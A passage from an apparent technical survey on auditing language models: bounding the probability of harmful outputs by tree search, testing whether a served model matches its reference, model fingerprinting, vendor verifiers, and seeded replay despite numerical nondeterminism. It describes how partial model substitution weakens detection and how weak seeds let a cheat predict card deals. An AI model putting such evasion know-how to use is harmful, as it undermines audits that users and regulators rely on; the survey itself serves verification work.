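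A forecast like this is useful for deciding where to look or how long to delay a release. It should not appear on a certificate as a confidence bound, because no one knows how often the method would be wrong on a new model and new prompts.

### Bounds from the tree of possible answers

An auditor who wants a guarantee can treat a model's possible answers as a tree. Each token is a choice between branches, and the model supplies the probability of every branch. The auditor follows some of the branches and adds up the probabilities of the answers they lead to.

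*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model that is asked to list some files and replies with a computer command. A reply is dangerous if it deletes files, changes permissions or reads the password file. After eight runs of the model, the program has found three safe replies with a total probability of 0.58 and a dangerous one with a probability of 0.09. The other 0.33 belongs to branches that it has not resolved. The chance of a dangerous reply is therefore between 9 percent and 9 + 33 = 42 percent. These limits have no confidence level because they involve no sampling.

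Raising the lower limit is much easier than reducing the upper one. Some commands in the example are dangerous whatever follows them. The program can raise the lower limit from 9 to 17 percent and save three runs by counting those branches as dangerous immediately. It cannot count a branch as safe just because it opens safely, since it may still lead to a dangerous command.

Long answers make the upper limit almost impossible to reduce. If every answer is 500 tokens long and no token has a probability above 0.9, the most likely answer has a probability of at most 0.9^500, or about 1 in 10^23. A program would have to examine more than 10^22 complete answers to show that the system's answers are nearly always harmless.

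Nazeri and colleagues therefore compute only a lower bound. Like Angell and colleagues, they find a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful answers from harmless ones, using 64 examples of each. They use this direction to choose which branch to explore next, favouring branches that are probable and similar to the harmful examples. When the judge classifies a partial answer as harmful, the program adds that answer's probability to the total and stops exploring the branch. A badly chosen direction wastes computation and can leave the bound too low to be useful, but the bound remains true because every probability in the total comes from the original model.

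One experiment prompted Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, sampling at temperature 1 from the ten most likely tokens at each step. A search that generated 1,000 tokens showed that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 1 in 2.4 million. Sampling the same number of tokens produced no harmful answers and gave a 95 percent interval of 0 to 5.2 percent. The judge only checked whether an answer named one of three common acids, so the bound can include answers that would not help anyone make a bomb.

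If the specification had limited such answers to 1 in 10 million, this result would prove that the model violated it, with no risk of a false alarm from chance. With a limit of 1 in a million, the result would be inconclusive, because the true rate could be just above the bound or several percent. At temperature 0.2, the same search gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10^19. The model may be far safer at that temperature, or the search may have missed its harmful answers, so even a lower bound this close to zero cannot show that the model meets a specification.

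BEAVER computes both limits. It always resolves the most probable open branch next, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order can resolve every partial answer above a chosen probability in fewer runs. Any answers BEAVER drops to save memory count toward the unresolved share, so the limits remain valid. BEAVER also produced the figures for leaked email addresses in Lumos.

The BEAVER paper tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each task. It classed a prompt as risky if the chance of a bad answer was provably above 10 percent, and safe if the chance was provably 10 percent or less. On a test of toxic language with Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER classed 281 prompts as risky and one as safe, and left 18 undecided. A sampling method with the same limit on runs could prove only 52 risky. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt.

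The limits were wide even though these answers had at most 32 tokens. For Qwen3-4B, the average chance of a toxic answer was between 9 and 32 percent. BEAVER stopped when no unresolved branch had a probability above 1 in 1,000, so a harm that occurred once in a million answers could easily remain hidden. Lowering that threshold to one in a million might not be enough, because the many branches below it could have a combined probability far above one in a million.

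Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, are even harder. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and computed limits only for the answer that followed. With two such models, 22 to 49 percent of the chains that had drafted secure code led to a final answer with more than a 10 percent chance of being insecure. The limits for each answer are guaranteed, but any claim about the model's reasoning as a whole is statistical because the chains were sampled.

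The same combination works for a population of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random from a distribution of adversarial instructions, used BEAVER to classify each one, and computed a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share that were risky. With 95 percent confidence, at least 42 percent of the prompts in their privacy test were risky for every model. They counted undecided prompts as not risky, so the true share could only be higher.

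### What access each method needs

| Method | Result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Estimate for one prompt | Weights, to build the proposal |
| Splitting (Liu and colleagues) | Estimate | Ability to continue chosen partial answers |
| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | Estimate over random prompts | Internal activations |
| Extrapolation from the worst prompts (Jones and colleagues) | Forecast for many more prompts | Repeated samples, or token probabilities to save work |
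| Steered tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Guaranteed lower bound on harm for one prompt | Weights and token probabilities |
| BEAVER (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Guaranteed lower and upper bounds for one prompt | Token probabilities |

Both guarantees apply only to harm as the judge defines it.

An outside auditor who can only send prompts and read answers can still forecast from repeated samples, but a prompt with an elicitation probability of one in a million will almost always show a rate of zero after 500 answers. The forecast therefore depends on some of the tested prompts being much riskier than that. For a guarantee about rare harms, the developer would have to run the tree search or give the auditor the access needed to run it.

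A lower bound from a tree search is easy to verify. The search produces a list of harmful answers with their probabilities, and anyone with the same weights can recompute those probabilities in one run per answer. A regulator could check the evidence against a model without repeating the search or trusting whoever carried it out. Checking evidence that a model is safe takes much more computation. Without better access, an auditor who can sample only 100,000 answers and sees no failures can certify only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 33,000. At a billion answers a day, that limit would still allow 30,000 failures a day.

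## Checking that a served model matches its reference

The tests so far apply only to the model that produced the samples, and users may get a different one. Many companies rent out access to models that others developed, and a customer who requests Llama 3 70B from one of them cannot see which model answers. The company can save money by *quantizing* the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Seventy billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The company might also substitute a smaller model, train the model further, or set it up incorrectly.

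An outside auditor usually can't check the files on a remote server, as a gambling laboratory would, so it has to compare the served model's outputs with those of the reference model. The reference can be a copy that the auditor runs or the developer's own service.

### Why a chi-square test fails on free text

To compare two samples with a chi-square test, the auditor lists every distinct answer and counts how often each model gave it. If the models are the same and the samples are equal in size, each model should account for about half the occurrences of any answer.

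Suppose the auditor collects 100 answers from each model, and all 200 are different. Each answer then appears once in one sample and never in the other, while its expected count is 0.5 in both. Each answer therefore adds 2 × 0.5²/0.5 = 1 to the chi-square statistic, for a total of 200. The total is 200 whenever all the answers differ, whether the models are identical or one writes in English and the other in Russian.

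The problem disappears when there are few possible outputs. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools an agent chooses from fixed lists, so it can rely on exact matches. For free text, the auditor needs to give credit for partial matches.

A *string kernel* does this by scoring how similar two texts are. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a simple one that lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. They combine these scores into a measure called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

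MMD = average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both samples come from the same distribution, two answers from different samples are on average as similar as two from the same sample, so the MMD should be close to zero.

### A permutation test by hand

Suppose an auditor asks two models how to return a parcel and gets three answers from each:

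| Reference model | Served model |
|---|---|
| Please send it back | Just send it over |
| Please send it today | Just bring it over |
| Please mail it back | Just send that over |

The first two reference answers match in three of their four positions. The three pairs of reference answers have 3, 3 and 2 matches, an average of 8/3, and so do the three pairs of served answers. The nine pairs that cross between the columns have 10 matches in total, an average of 10/9. The MMD is therefore:

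8/3 + 8/3 − 2 × 10/9 = 3.11

To find out whether chance could explain a value this large, the auditor shuffles the answers. If the models are the same, each of the ten ways of dividing the six answers into two groups of three was equally likely. Swapping "Please send it today" with "Just bring it over" gives an MMD of 0.33, and the other eight divisions give −0.22 or −0.78. The real division has the highest value of the ten, so the p-value is 1 in 10.

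That is the lowest possible p-value with three answers from each model. Four from each would allow 35 divisions and lower the minimum to 2.9 percent, which is low enough for a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate. Larger samples have too many divisions to list, so the auditor shuffles the answers at random several hundred times instead.

### What the kernel test detected

Gao and colleagues tried the method on five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They prompted each model to continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages, generating up to 50 tokens at temperature 1, then compared the original with quantized and watermarked copies. With an average of ten samples per prompt from each of the two models being compared, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent at a 5 percent false alarm rate. It had much less power to distinguish 16-bit weights from the 32-bit originals.

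The test also detected further training more than half the time, even after only 42 training steps. Training on computer code changed how the model continued Wikipedia articles enough for the test to detect the difference. When Gao and colleagues swapped in a different model, the test detected every swap except some within the Llama family, which it caught only about three quarters of the time.

The kernel compares texts one position at a time, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. For example, one model might reply "Yes, refunded" or "No, declined" with equal probability, while another replies "Yes, declined" or "No, refunded" with equal probability. Each word is equally common in its position under both models, so the true MMD is zero, even though the second model's replies are always contradictory. Some kernels can detect any difference in principle, but Gao and colleagues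 found that these kernels needed more samples to detect the changes providers are likely to make.

"Model Equality Testing" (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports tests of 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024, each one company's service for one of four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its outputs differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Eleven failed, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon Bedrock. The tests had a false alarm rate of 1 percent, so chance alone would produce fewer than one failure on average. No audit cost more than a dollar. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test, and the paper discloses the connection.

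These results are more than two years old and should not be used to judge the same companies today, but they show how large an undisclosed difference can be. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. The Perplexity version's answers to a prompt were also unusually similar to one another, possibly because it ran at a lower temperature than requested.

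### The rank-based uniformity test

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) query the served model once for each of 100 prompts. These are ordinary user prompts, so the audit looks much like normal traffic. For each prompt, they also draw 100 answers from a reference copy on their own computer.

The reference model then scores all 101 answers. At each token, it ranks the whole vocabulary by probability, and an answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. An answer made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero, and less likely tokens raise the score. If the served answer scores higher than 73 of the 100 reference answers, its position is 0.73. When the two models are the same, the positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

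To check this, the auditor sorts the n positions from lowest to highest and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i]²

Here r_i is the i-th lowest position, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where it would be if the positions were evenly spaced. With four prompts, positions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a value of 0.02. Positions of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, which is above the 5 percent limit of about 0.45 and suggests that the served model chooses unlikely words too often.

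Zhu and colleagues compared this test with the kernel test, allowing each 100 queries to the served model. They varied the share of requests that went to a quantized copy from zero to 100 percent and averaged the power over that range:

| Quantized copy | Rank test | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39 percent | 21 percent |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64 percent | 63 percent |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 59 percent | 50 percent |
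| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 5 percent | 4 percent |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13 percent | 16 percent |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 5 percent | 9 percent |

Raising the alarm at random 5 percent of the time would score 5 percent, so neither method was much use against 8-bit copies. But the rank test scored 86 to 90 percent when the provider had added hidden instructions that encouraged harmful answers. Part of its advantage over the kernel test may come from using 10,000 reference answers rather than 100. The rank test also needs the reference model's token probabilities, so it can't be used for models whose developers keep the weights private.

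The two tests disagreed about Hugging Face's version of Mistral 7B. The kernel test rejected it every time, while the rank test rejected it only 19 percent of the time. Zhu and colleagues suspect the cause was a missing space at the start of each answer. Dropping the space shifts every character by one place, which ruins the kernel test's comparison by position. When they put the space back, the kernel test's rejection rate fell to 21 percent.

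Both methods check only that the outputs fit the reference distribution. *DiFR* (2025) notes that neither uses a shared random seed, which an auditor would need to replay an answer token by token.

### Where the simpler checks fail

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested a wider range of methods, mostly for detecting quantization. They trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of a model, but the classifiers told quantized copies from originals no better than chance. Similar classifiers can tell entirely different models apart with about 98 percent accuracy.

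Asking a model what it is reveals little more than the name of its model family. When Cai and colleagues asked models for their number of parameters or level of quantization, the answers were correct less than 5 percent of the time. One line of hidden instructions telling the model that it was Llama often changed the name it gave.

Standard benchmarks were not sensitive enough either. The original Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on a general knowledge test, and an 8-bit copy scored 77.8 percent. Comparing answers word for word was too sensitive, because even at temperature zero, none of 100 answers from commercial services exactly matched the answer from the same model on the researchers' own machine.

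Token probabilities gave the strongest signal, but many providers do not disclose them, and they varied slightly between GPU types and software versions. Cai and colleagues see more promise in hardware that can attest to which model it is running.

Cai and colleagues found the kernel test less effective than Gao and colleagues did. Its power stayed below 20 percent against 8-bit copies of smaller models, although the prompts, answer length and temperature were much the same in both studies. Cai and colleagues estimated chance variation by shuffling, whereas Gao and colleagues drew fresh samples from the reference. Shuffling can reduce power somewhat but probably does not explain such a large gap. An auditor should therefore measure the test's power against a quantized copy of the model in question before relying on a pass.

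A provider can also hide a substitute model by using it for only some requests. If the substitute handles a share q of them, the MMD falls to q² times its value under complete substitution. At a share of 20 percent, the MMD is 4 percent of that value, and the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many samples to detect the substitution. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues with larger models, power at that share had fallen to about 5 percent, the same as the false alarm rate. Newer methods do better. With 200 queries, *API-TAIL* (2026) detected a 10 percent substitution between 33 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the prompts.

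### Identifying a model from single words

Language models asked for a random number tend to give the same few numbers. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses this tendency to identify models. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Because each answer is a single word, repeats are common and the auditor can compare frequencies directly.

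Bruckner asked 165 models ten such questions, on topics such as numbers, letters, colours and animals, in four languages. Most models answered each of the 40 versions 30 times. The 326,047 responses cost $34.44 in total. To compare two models, Bruckner computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common, and averaged it over the questions. The median was 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between different models.

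The auditor accepts a claimed identity if the distance falls below a threshold. A low threshold rejects more genuine models and a high one accepts more impostors. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equally common:

| Questions used | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3 percent |
| 4 | 13.2 percent |
| 8 | 10.6 percent |
| 16 | 9.5 percent |
| 40 | 7.3 percent |

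The method needs only 240 one-word responses, 15 for each of 16 questions, so it is good for screening, but it is too inaccurate to support an accusation. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, a test with a 7.3 percent error rate would flag about 46 of them, along with about 69 endpoints serving the right model.

That rate also applies only to entirely different models; Bruckner did not measure how often the method catches a quantized copy. The genuine comparisons used two halves of the same collection of answers. When the reference came instead from a different provider of the same model, a genuine pair was closer than an impostor pair 88 percent of the time, down from 97 percent. The auditor should therefore record where the reference answers came from. *KBF* (2026), which tests another identification method on 16 commercial endpoints, fixes the provider for this reason and turns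 off automatic rerouting.

Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model and found ten whose answers were further apart than the closest 5 percent of pairs of different models. The paper overstates this result when it says the ten pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do. One of its examples, GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and on OpenAI's own service, has a distance of 0.39, which is less than the 0.46 typical of different models. The largest distance was 0.72, between two versions of Llama 3.2 3B. Bruckner stresses that updated weights, permitted quantization or caching could explain such differences.

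The method requires a direct answer, so Bruckner excluded models that always reason before they reply. That rules out GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning developers cannot turn off. The method therefore cannot check some of the models that auditors would most want to verify.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so any company can serve them. In 2025 it released a test for these companies, explaining in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that the model's performance varied from vendor to vendor and that customers had no easy way to check.

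Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each vendor. In each one, the model can either reply in words or call a tool, such as a search engine. The first measure is how closely the vendor's decisions to call a tool match those of Moonshot's own service:

F1 = 2 × requests where both called a tool / (vendor's calls + Moonshot's calls)

The second is the share of the vendor's tool calls that have the required format. The two measures exposed different problems in the results for one version, Kimi K2 0905, from 15 November 2025:

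| Vendor | F1 | Calls in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 80 percent or more | 100 percent |
| DeepInfra | 80 percent or more | 100 percent |
| Together | 80 percent or more | 72.0 percent |
| Groq | 69.5 percent | 100 percent |
| Nebius | 50.6 percent | 84.5 percent |

Moonshot set the pass mark by running its own service several times. For this version, its runs had an average F1 of 84 percent and a minimum of 82.7 percent, so it accepted scores above 80 percent. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the average was 76 percent and the pass mark was 73 percent. Even a perfect copy would score well below 100 percent because the model's output is partly random.

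This F1 score is a weak test of whether two distributions match. Moonshot's service called a tool in 1,958 of the 4,000 requests to K2 Thinking. A vendor whose model called one every time would have an F1 of 66 percent, only seven points below the pass mark. One vendor, Chutes, made 3,657 calls and scored 68 percent. A less random model could also score higher than a faithful copy. Suppose the model calls a tool with probability 0.76 in one group of requests and never in the rest. Two faithful runs would have an F1 of about 76 percent, but a vendor whose model always called a tool in the first group and never in the rest would get 86 percent. Comparing the total number of calls would reveal both faults.

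Many low scores have innocent causes. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran the test on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The first run produced only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. The engineer traced this to three faults:

- A *chat template* turns a conversation into the single text that the model reads. For security reasons, vLLM ignored a setting that Kimi's template had not properly declared. The text therefore lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continued the conversation instead of answering.
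- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, and the template copied the list's programming notation into the prompt.
- vLLM expected the label of each tool call to follow a strict pattern. If the model wrote "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2", the program discarded the whole call.

After the fixes, vLLM produced 1,007 valid calls. In many of the remaining 318 attempts, the model called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can generate. A vendor could therefore serve the right weights and still fail, so a certificate should specify whether the reference is the weights alone or the developer's complete service.

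Moonshot later replaced the test with a broader one, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. According to *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported came from wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot began to enforce the right temperature and top-p on its own service. It then found that results from other companies' services often differed from its own. The verifier first confirms that the vendor enforces the required settings, then runs five benchmarks. Two check how the vendor processes images, and one uses long mathematics problems to detect quantization damage and memory faults that would not show up in short answers. The other two are the earlier tool-call test and a programming test that checks the model as an agent. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

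Moonshot also gives companies early access to new models so that they can find such faults before customers do. It has published half of the tool-call requests, and EvalScope's *k2 verifier* lets anyone run these 2,000 against a vendor. Keeping the other half private makes it harder for vendors to prepare for the test.

### How much difference to tolerate

Two unmodified copies of a model rarely have exactly the same output distribution, because different chips and software round numbers differently. When Zhu and colleagues changed the graphics chip, the rank test with 100 queries rejected the second chip 6 to 9 percent of the time, close to its false alarm rate of 5 percent. With enough queries, though, a test of exact equality would fail every provider, so the auditor has to decide which differences are acceptable.

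One solution is to list the acceptable versions, as Gao and colleagues did with 16-bit and 32-bit weights. The auditor tests the served model against each version and fails it only if it differs from all of them. The false alarm rate stays at its stated level if the served model matches a listed version. An unlisted chip or software update could still cause the model to fail the test.

A more general solution is to set a maximum distance from the reference. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, work out what this would require for whole texts. Their reference is a weighted automaton, a network of states with a number on every transition. Multiplying the numbers along each path that produces a text, then adding the products, gives the text's probability. The distance between a model and the automaton is the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute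 differences between the probabilities they assign. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test should accept a model whose distance is below a tolerance ε and reject one whose distance is above it.

The test first finds a length that the reference exceeds with probability less than ε/3. It rejects the model if more than ε/3 of the sampled texts are longer than that, and otherwise compares the shorter ones with the reference. If there are k possible texts up to that length, the number of samples grows in proportion to:

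√k / ε² + (k / log k) × log(1/δ)

The first term is roughly the number of samples needed to test for exact equality, and the second is the number needed to tolerate small differences. With a million possible texts, √k is 1,000 but k / log k is about 72,000. For texts of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, k is close to 10^94 and the test is impossible. Agarwal and colleagues have not run it on a real language model. Their guarantee also requires a gap between the distances the test accepts and those it rejects, because no finite sample can distinguish a model just inside the tolerance from one just outside.

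The practical tests avoid this problem by measuring something simpler than the full distance, but what they measure may not matter to users. In the data from Gao and colleagues, differences in MMD explained only about 39 percent of the variation in differences in accuracy on programming problems. Some pairs of endpoints produced very different texts but had similar accuracy, often because both were nearly always wrong in different ways.

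Auditors usually do better to set the tolerance for a property that matters. Suppose the reference model refuses 20 percent of a set of requests, and the auditor will accept a difference of up to 2 percentage points. A test of equality is a poor way to check whether the served model is within that tolerance. With 100 answers from each model, the test would have a more than 60 percent chance of passing a served model that refused 30 percent of requests. With a million answers from each, it would usually fail one that refused 20.2 percent.

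An *equivalence test* starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the models differ by more than the tolerance. The served model passes only if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2 points. A model outside the tolerance passes at most about 5 percent of the time, and a model within it is more likely to pass with a larger sample. With 8,700 answers from each model, an unchanged model would pass about 90 percent of the time. With 2,000 from each, it would almost never pass, because the interval would be wider than the 4-point range allowed.

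## Controlling seeds and replaying outputs

A software random number generator computes its whole sequence of numbers from a starting value, the *seed*. The seed of a lottery draw has to stay secret until the draw, because a player who learned it could work out the winning numbers. Auditors need it afterwards to *replay* the draw, regenerating it from its recorded inputs, settings and seed to check that the operator produced it as stated. Investigators did this with the rigged lottery draws in Wisconsin. Replaying a language model's answer is harder because the same seed often fails to reproduce it.

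### Seeding rules for gambling machines

Under Gaming Laboratories International's 2026 draft of GLI-19, a software generator must not repeat an earlier stream of numbers, and two copies of a generator must not produce the same stream, unless the regulator approves an exception. A slot machine that started from the same seed every morning would give the same sequence of spins every day, and a player who kept notes could exploit this. A laboratory that tested only one day's spins would not detect the repetition.

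The draft also requires a large enough set of possible seeds. A 52-card deck has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, but a 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so an online card game that shuffles with one could never deal most of those orders. A cheat who knew the algorithm and saw the first five cards in order could try every seed and narrow them to about 15. Two more cards would almost certainly identify the right seed and reveal the rest of the deck.

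Finally, the generator's state after seeding must be impossible to calculate or reasonably estimate. A seed taken only from a millisecond clock would break this rule, because a cheat who knew the minute the machine started would have just 60,000 seeds to try. The draft and the federal rule for electronic bingo, which FindLaw reproduces, both allow timestamps combined with other values, such as the generator's earlier outputs.

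The draft assumes that an attacker may have the source code. The attacker must still be unable to predict future outputs from past ones, or to force the generator into a known state by feeding it chosen inputs. If someone learns the state, it must be useless for prediction or soon become so, for example because the generator mixes in fresh randomness from outside. AGCO, the Ontario regulator, requires a mechanism that prevents anyone from determining the seeds.

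### Commit and reveal

These rules protect the operator from players but do little to reassure a player who suspects the operator of changing results after seeing the bets. The draft therefore includes rules for "provably fair" games, which GLI (2026) lists among the additions to the standard. These games use a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly recover a long random text from its code or find two texts with the same code. Changing one letter also changes the code. With the common hash SHA-256, the code for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

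A game then goes through five steps:

1. The operator generates a random server seed and publishes its hash before accepting the bet.
2. The player, or the player's device, supplies a client seed, which the operator may not change.
3. A published algorithm combines the two seeds with a counter and converts the result into the game's outcome. The counter changes with every game, so the same two seeds can serve several games.
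4. After the game, the operator reveals the server seed.
5. The player hashes the revealed seed, compares the result with the published hash, and recomputes the outcome.

The operator may build the checking tool into its own platform, but a suspicious player would do better to use independent software.

The client seed is meant to stop an operator from generating server seeds until one gives a result it likes, and only then publishing the hash. If a player wins half of all games, the operator would need to try about 1,000 server seeds to find one that makes the player lose ten games in a row, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The operator can still do this if it learns the client seed before publishing the hash. The draft requires both seeds before the game starts but does not specify which must come first.

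The draft also leaves the timing of the reveal unclear. It lets one server seed cover several games but requires the operator to reveal the seed at the end of "the game". A player who received the seed after the first game could compute the outcomes of the others, so the operator has to wait until the last game that uses the seed has ended. A *verifiable random function* avoids this problem by letting the holder of a secret key prove that a random value is correct without revealing the key. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) lists electronic lotteries among its uses.

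A successful check shows that the outcome follows from the seed the operator committed to, so nobody changed it afterwards. It does not show that the odds are fair. Suppose an operator advertises a coin toss, but the algorithm pays the player only when the random value is below 0.45. Every toss would still pass the player's check. A player could discover the bias by reading the algorithm or recording many tosses. The draft keeps its separate requirements for the distribution of outcomes and the payout percentage.

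### Replaying a single token

The software that samples a language model's tokens also takes its random values from a seeded generator. In the refund example, "Yes", "No" and "Please" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so a seed that gives a random value of 0.62 makes the shop assistant say "No". An auditor who has the same seed and computes the same probabilities must also get "No".

Now suppose the auditor's computer rounds numbers slightly differently and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.501 and "No" a probability of 0.299. The value 0.62 still selects "No". The token changes only if the random value falls between 0.500 and 0.501, which happens once in 1,000 draws. But if every token in a 500-token answer carried the same risk, at least one would change in 39 percent of answers, and the model would continue from a different text after the first change.

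The gambling rule against synchronised generators applies here too. If an auditor sends the shop assistant the same message 299 times with the same seed, the first random value might be 0.62 in every conversation. An assistant that says "Yes" half the time would then say "No" 299 times, and the auditor would have only one independent observation. Varying the messages would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the conversations would still share random values. The auditor should give each conversation its own seed, for example by hashing a master seed together with the conversation's number.

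### Why the same seed can give different text

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that language models give varying results mainly because the size of the batch (the requests a server processes together) varies. The result for one row of a matrix can change when the graphics chip processes that row together with others, because batch size affects how the chip divides up long sums. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which the chip's parallel parts finish their work, but a chip that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly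 the same result each time. The server would give identical answers to an identical set of requests, but a customer can't control what other customers send.

To measure the effect, the lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight giving it as "New York City". Fixing the seed could not have prevented this, because the software makes no random draws at temperature zero.

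*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of chips could also change a model's answers, especially in reasoning models, where a tiny difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Changes like these may have little effect on an overall failure rate, since some will correct an error while others introduce one. But they are a serious problem for replay, because an honest provider could fail the check.

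### Servers that repeat themselves exactly

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by making the chip add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. The usual software might split a sum of 1,000 terms into four pieces of 250 for one batch size and into a different number of pieces for another. The lab's version always uses pieces of 256, which gives three full pieces and one of 232. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

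The fixed order made the server slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after the lab improved one component. *LLM-42* (2026) reported that a single request for a repeatable answer could cut the speed of a whole batch by more than half, and suggested that this was why companies used such modes mainly for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74 percent and proposed padding batches with dummy entries, so that every batch has the same shape and the chip can keep using its fast programs.

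By November, the slowdown from exact replay had shrunk considerably. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast programs already add numbers in a fixed order, and that the variation comes from the server's choice among programs. Their system fixes only the parts of that choice that depend on the batch. Each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as on a standard server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes built into vLLM and SGLang, two popular serving programs. A provider can no longer easily argue that exact replay is too slow, at least for the kinds of open model in these tests.

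Some modes that are supposed to give repeatable answers do not always do so. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the scores a model gave to every possible next token when the server did the same work in different ways. The table shows how often the scores were exactly equal in vLLM's repeatable mode, using one of the two attention programs tested.

| What differed between the two runs | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
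|---|---|---|
| The other requests in the batch | 296 of 296 | 193 of 296 |
| How the server divided up a long prompt | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Whether the model wrote the text or read it afterwards | 384 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| Whether the server reused work from an earlier request | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

Any difference between the scores a model computes when writing a text and when reading it matters to auditors, because the fastest way to check an answer is to run the finished text through the model in one pass. A mismatch does not always change the chosen token, but it rules out a check that requires exact equality. Qin and colleagues' engine produced matching scores in all 5,488 of their comparisons across seven models, and they support it with machine-checked proofs, but it is slower than the standard modes.

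Exact repetition is not evidence of quality. A server with the wrong weights would repeat the same wrong answers exactly. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can meet their definition and still give answers that its designers did not intend.

### Checking an answer despite rounding differences

An auditor often has different chips from the provider, so it cannot expect their outputs to match exactly. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues designed *DiFR* for this situation. The provider and the auditor use the same seed, and the auditor measures how far each token is from the one that the trusted copy of the model would have chosen.

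The method works with the way vLLM draws tokens. Instead of laying the probabilities end to end, vLLM adds a random number from the seeded generator to each token's score and picks the highest total. The random numbers come from a distribution, the Gumbel distribution, that gives each token exactly its intended probability. At temperature 1, the shop assistant's first token might look like this:

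| Token | Score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| "No" | 1.49 | 0.90 | 2.39 |
| "Please" | 1.08 | −0.30 | 0.78 |

The auditor expects "No". If the provider's answer begins with "Yes", the margin is 2.39 − 2.10 = 0.29, and if it begins with "Please", the margin is 1.61. A small margin could result from rounding, but a large one is hard to explain that way. The auditor caps extreme margins, averages them over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest servers. More than 98 percent of tokens normally match exactly and have a margin of zero.

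Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with various faults. The next table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. Each figure is the probability that a sample from a faulty server scores worse than one from an honest server, so 50 percent is no better than guessing.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights stored in 4 bits | Working memory stored in 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
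|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 71% | 59% | 50% |
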